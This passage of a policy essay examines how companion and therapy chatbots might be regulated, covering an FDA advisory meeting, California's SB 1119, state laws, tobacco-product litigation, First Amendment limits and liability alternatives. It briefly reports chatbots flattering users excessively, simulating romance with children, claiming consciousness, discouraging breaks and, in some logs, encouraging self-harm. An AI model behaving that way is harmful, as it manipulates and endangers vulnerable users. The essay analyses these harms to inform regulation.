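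The FDA stayed within its traditional limits when it asked outside experts about AI therapy in November 2025. According to the FDA's minutes, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion. The agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

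The FDA asked the committee to consider an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could shorten waits for care, but they wanted better evidence than most chatbot trials provide. They asked for:

- a stronger comparison than a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used;
- measures of how well people function in daily life as well as their symptom scores;
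- the rate at which the chatbot misses signs of danger;
- tracking of overuse after release.

The FDA then asked about a series of changes to the chatbot, first selling it without a prescription, then letting it diagnose depression by itself, and finally letting it diagnose and treat several conditions. Members thought the risk was much higher without a prescription and highest for the last version. For patients aged 21 and under, they wanted large trials in that age group and continuous oversight by clinicians.

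These demands overlap with the evidence file proposed earlier, but they concern patients. The committee's advice does not account for a healthy teenager who starts using a companion app because it is on the market. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, told the meeting that the line between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, because a user can quickly move from mild problems to a crisis. Sneha Dave, who runs an organization for young patients, urged the FDA to regulate companions as devices. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, answered that existing rules handle the main risks of wellness products.

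In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that would rank their risk by how independently the software acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify which software functions count as devices. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for strong monitoring afterward, which resembles the provisional authorization suggested earlier for chatbots.

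Formal policy could be years away, since the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper in 2019. The new paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers, according to its summary page. The FDA has received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two-part ranking but asks the FDA not to apply it to software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, which would keep most companion chatbots outside the system.

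### California's risk assessments and audits

States have moved faster. California's SB 1119 became law on September 10, 2026. It builds on a 2025 law that made companies adopt a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The new law (text published by CalMatters, 2026) comes closer to requiring review before sale than most state laws on companion chatbots.

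From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must write a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified version. The company must summarize its tests for each type of harm the law covers, describe its methods and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, but no official has to read the assessment before release. A substantial modification is one that "materially changes its functionality or performance". That could include an update like the one that made ChatGPT too flattering, although the company would be the first to judge whether an update qualifies.

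The law covers foreseeable physical harm, which clearly includes suicide. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company could argue that this excludes delusions or attachments that would develop only in an unusually vulnerable child, even though such children may suffer most of the harm.

The law also requires each company to hire an independent auditor, who reports on whether it has followed the rules. The first audits of products already available are due by January 2029. After that, a new product needs an audit before it launches, and so does a modification that the company's own assessment finds riskier for children. But the auditor does not grant permission to sell the product. The full report is confidential, and although the attorney general can request it with cause, it remains confidential after the state receives it.

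Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so OpenAI and Google will be audited first. The exemption protects small developers from the cost, but it may also cover many of the riskiest products. Character.AI, whose characters did badly in the Singapore crisis tests, presumably earned far less than the threshold before its bankruptcy.

A company can avoid both the risk assessment and the audits by keeping children out, but it must then check ages and publish a description of how it does so. This is similar to the FDA's arrangement with Glas, except that California doesn't consider whether the product benefits adults or require a test of how many children get through.

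The law controls specific features of products that do admit children. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and push notifications stay off. Memory of past conversations is also off by default, though the rule is looser from age 16. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, flattering the child excessively, claiming to be conscious or discouraging breaks.

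The trials described earlier support the limits on romance and flattery better than the limit on memory. All the trials tested adults, so the legislature was partly guessing.

A negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child, or up to $500 million if it affects 100,000 children. Families can also sue over actual harm. The risk of penalties and lawsuits gives companies a reason to take the assessment seriously even though nobody has to approve it.

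### The twelve state laws

SB 1119 adds to the laws that twelve states had passed by September. All twelve require the AI disclosures and suicide protocols mentioned earlier. Ten also impose duties toward minors, such as blocking sexual content or limiting rewards that keep them chatting, according to Tobey and colleagues. The exceptions are Rhode Island's law and New York's, which was one of the first to take effect.

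Connecticut comes closest to barring products from the market. It forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a single harmful reply shows that a chatbot is capable of one, and no number of clean test chats can prove that it will never give one. Courts may interpret "reasonably foreseeable" more leniently.

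The table compares these laws with the tobacco test.

| Element | Tobacco law | FDA device review | California's SB 1119 | Typical state companion law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Yes | Yes, for most higher-risk devices | Yes, if children may use the product | Crisis protocol only |
| Regulator's order before sale | Yes | Yes, for most higher-risk devices | No | No |
| Benefits counted | For everyone | For patients | No | No |
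| Uptake by non-users counted | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Vulnerable groups covered | Within the total | Patients studied | Children | People in crisis, usually children |

None of the state laws requires a net benefit. A chatbot could comply with every law in the last column and still make its users lonelier, as in the French trial. But a state can enforce a ban on simulated romance with children next year, before anyone has measured loneliness across a population.

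### What tobacco companies have tested in court

Vaping companies have challenged most parts of the FDA's review, so a legislature can see which parts held up. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), companies argued that the FDA had misled applicants about what evidence it wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the agency, finding no unlawful change of position on the flavor comparison. It noted that the 2009 Act "expressly contemplates comparisons of different tobacco products", a passage the Fifth Circuit quoted in *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). But the Supreme Court didn't decide whether the FDA should have adopted the added-benefit test by publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments.

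In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the public health standard is too vague to be constitutional. A law is too vague when people can't tell what it forbids, and the judges reasoned that the standard forbids nothing, since it only guides the FDA's decision on an application. The prohibition on selling without an order is clear. The court also rejected the argument that Congress gave away too much power by letting the FDA extend the Act to new kinds of tobacco product.

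Two months later, in *NicQuid*, another Fifth Circuit panel ruled against the FDA on the question the Supreme Court had left open. It held that the added-benefit test was in practice a binding rule, because the agency had settled on it in internal memos and then applied it to more than a million products. The panel concluded that the FDA should therefore have given companies a chance to comment first. The June panel had described the same test as leaving the FDA flexible discretion. The August panel reconciled the two decisions by saying the June ruling concerned only a specific term in the 2009 Act.

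Part of the court's August reasoning is weaker than it looks. The court accepted a calculation that the FDA had authorized four of 1.2 million flavored e-cigarettes, or about 0.000333%. That figure exaggerates how many companies the FDA turned away, because one company can file thousands of applications. The FDA also waived the added-benefit test for Glas in May, which suggests that its reviewers had some discretion by then, but the court treated that as a separate decision about one company.

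The ruling was also narrower than some news coverage implied. It set aside the denials in seven combined cases, while the 1.2 million figure is the FDA's total for flavored products. Even the winning companies' lawyers, Keller and Heckman, accept in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026) that the court neither rejected the test on its merits nor allowed anyone to sell the products. The FDA can still consider comparative evidence and can adopt the test again after taking comments.

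The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has upheld the FDA's approach. Companies can often sue in the court that is more likely to rule for them. NicQuid is based outside the Fifth Circuit, but it could sue there because it filed jointly with a Texas retailer.

A chatbot regulator would be open to the same challenge if it invented its main test while reviewing applications. It would have a better defense at first, because agencies may decide case by case when they lack experience with a problem, but that defense would weaken with each decision. But making rules is slow. The Fifth Circuit counted four product standards that the FDA had proposed since 2017 but not finalized.

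A chatbot statute could prevent much of this litigation by settling some questions in advance:

- It should name the products it covers by what they do, and say whether the regulator may add others.
- It should define the comparator, and say whether the regulator judges a product by its own record or by that of similar products.
- It should state how much evidence of benefit a maker needs, and any cap on harm to minors or other groups.
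- It should set a deadline for rules on the required studies, which must come before the deadline for applications.
- It should send all appeals to one court.

Congress should decide in the statute how much harm to accept in return for a benefit, but leave the choice of studies to agency rules, because researchers will find better tests and Congress can't update a statute every year.

### Is a license to sell a chatbot a license to speak?

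Unlike an e-cigarette, which affects health through nicotine and other chemicals, a chatbot does so mostly through words, which the First Amendment may protect. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get the government's permission before speaking. A law that kept a chatbot off the market until an official approved its replies could be a prior restraint.

If it did, a chatbot law copied from the tobacco law would be especially hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must act quickly and must go to court to stop a film and prove that it is unprotected. Section 910(c) puts the burden of proof on the maker, and the FDA has taken years over some applications. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court required "narrow, objective, and definite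 standards" for permits to march. "Appropriate for the protection of the public health" does not meet that requirement, so a court could strike down a chatbot law that used this wording, even though the wording survived a vagueness challenge for e-cigarettes.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's output is speech in this sense. In favor, the developer chooses how a model should respond, and users have a right to receive information. Against, no person chooses the wording of a particular reply, and the company often can't predict it. In the Garcia case, the judge declined in May 2025 to hold that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage", but allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive it. The case settled before the judge had to decide the question. Also in May 2025, a Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over a false ChatGPT answer, applying the usual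 constitutional protections for speakers. That fits better with treating the output as speech.

The history of film suggests that courts could change their minds about chatbots. In 1915 the Supreme Court decided that showing movies was a business without free-speech protection, which let states license films. It reversed that view in 1952. A law that treats chatbots as merely products could be struck down after a similar reversal.

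A law is easier to defend if it regulates what a product does apart from its words. It could limit daily rewards, push notifications or time spent, though even time limits restrict access to conversation. A rule against flattery or simulated romance would be harder to defend because it directly controls what the chatbot says. But the features with the clearest effects in trials, such as warmth and flattery, consist mostly of words.

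Supporters of a license can point out that the government licenses therapists, who also work by talking, and that the FDA reviews medical software that gives advice. These comparisons are strongest for a chatbot sold as treatment and weaker for a companion chatbot, which doesn't act as a professional. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat even professional speech as a separate category with weaker First Amendment protection.

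Age checks have had firmer legal support since *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to verify their visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6 to 3, reasoning that the state may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults of proving their age is incidental. That reasoning probably covers an age check before erotic role-play, but it doesn't clearly cover one before a conversation about loneliness, because minors generally have a right to hear speech that isn't obscene for them.

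The closer precedent for ordinary companionship may be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but they showed correlation rather than cause, and the Court held that the state had to bear the risk of that uncertainty. A population test puts that risk on the maker, who loses if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Chatbot regulators now have some randomized trials, which is more than California had, but the trials were short and most of the effects they found were small.

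SB 1119 may face its own legal challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of an earlier California law that made online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. California can argue that SB 1119 concerns the behavior of a company's own product, while the earlier law pushed companies to judge other people's speech. The success of that argument may depend on whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

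An official who can refuse to authorize a chatbot because it harms mental health could also use that power against one whose political answers the government dislikes. A legislature could reduce this risk by forbidding the regulator to consider viewpoints, requiring it to publish every test scenario after use, and giving companies a quick appeal. Limiting review to a few relationship features would reduce the risk further.

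### Cost, delay and moral panic

Business groups mainly object to cost and delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a system for medical AI that is too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. At the FDA meeting, the head of a small software company complained about the regulatory and financial hurdles small firms face. These comments concern medical devices, but a test covering ordinary chatbots would impose similar costs on many more companies.

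Delaying approval can harm people as well as reduce profits. Suppose the invented chatbot with ten million users waits six months for a decision. If it would add 1,000 healthy years annually, the delay loses 500 of them. If it would instead take away 4,000 healthy years annually and stay on sale for a year before being removed, refusing it saves 4,000. If all applications are for products like these two, the review does more good than harm when more than one in nine is for the harmful kind.

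That calculation favors the review by assuming that the regulator never makes a mistake and that users don't move to something worse. It also leaves out benefits beyond health, which could make the loss from a six-month delay much larger for a general-purpose chatbot. Delay is easier to justify for a new relationship feature, because people could keep using the rest of the chatbot while the regulator examined it.

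Another objection is that the rules would protect the largest companies. The tobacco experience supports this. Juul could afford to submit many studies, while many small makers of vaping liquid had no studies that met the FDA's requirements. Similarly, OpenAI could pay for a trial more easily than a new competitor could. Shared testing laboratories and studies of a common underlying model would only partly help.

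Exempting small companies, as California does for audits, leaves out apps with poor safety records. A threshold based on how many minors use a product would fit the risk better than one based on revenue. An app that many minors use would then need a full review even if it made little money, while one that few minors use would need only cheap behavior tests.

Critics can also argue that worries about chatbots are a moral panic. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court listed earlier fears that dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books would harm children. Most of those fears now look exaggerated, and a few terrible stories about chatbots can spread quickly even if millions of users are fine. This is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits and news reports to estimate harm, but it doesn't refute evidence from randomized trials or from logs in which a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves.

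A population test can guard against panic because it makes a regulator count the people a product helps. But if the maker has the burden of proof and nobody can measure benefits or harms well, a frightened regulator could refuse almost any product by citing the lack of evidence. A statute could limit this by requiring the regulator to present some evidence of a plausible harm before asking a company to disprove it. That requirement would also make the law easier to defend under the First Amendment.

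Adults may object that they should decide for themselves whether to use a companion chatbot. Many who use one know that it is software and enjoy it anyway. The tobacco law leaves adults some choice by keeping cigarettes legal, although it allows new products only if they improve public health. For adults who aren't in crisis, clear information and a way to turn off manipulative features may be enough, since most of the measured effects are small.

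### Liability and testing without a license

Instead of requiring licenses, legislatures could make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that injured people could sue over defective designs or missing warnings without first having to argue that software is a product.

Liability has some advantages over a population test. It compensates victims, and a company doesn't have to wait for permission or predict how its chatbot will affect millions of people. A court can decide that a broken parental alert was a defect without knowing whether the chatbot makes the average user lonelier. The threat of large payments also gives companies a reason to fix dangers that a regulator hasn't thought of.

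But lawsuits deal poorly with small harms spread across many people. If a design makes ten million users slightly lonelier, few of them will know, and hardly any could prove it. Families in suicide cases would still have to prove causation, and a company with little money can go bankrupt before it pays.

Authorization can also limit liability. At the FDA meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies could use authorization as a defense against lawsuits by people they had harmed. This has happened with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most rigorous form of approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety. The 2009 tobacco law avoids this by expressly preserving state product liability claims. A chatbot law should do the same, especially if the regulator authorizes products before anyone can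 measure rare harms.

Another option is mandatory testing, in which a company would have to submit its chatbot to an outside laboratory before release and publish the results, but wouldn't need anyone's approval. Parents could then compare products on a standard crisis test, and journalists would notice a product that failed. At the FDA meeting, two speakers from MIT proposed requiring companies to provide an interface where independent researchers, clinicians and patients could simulate crises. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested a model based on clinician credentialing, in which reviewers would examine transcripts or simulated conversations.

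Testing would be cheaper than a population estimate and less like censorship, although companies could still object to being forced to publish reports. It could also start before researchers agree on how to measure dependence. Its main weakness is that many people won't read the results. A teenager attached to a character may not care how it scored, and a company might decide that a bad score costs less than making its product safer but less engaging.

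A legislature could therefore combine published tests with a few firm limits, such as the cap on harmful replies suggested earlier. If a chatbot exceeded a limit, the regulator would have to go to court to keep it off the market. The regulator would then bear the burden of proof, as *Freedman* requires, but it would need to show only that the chatbot failed a test. That is much easier than showing how the chatbot affected a population's health.
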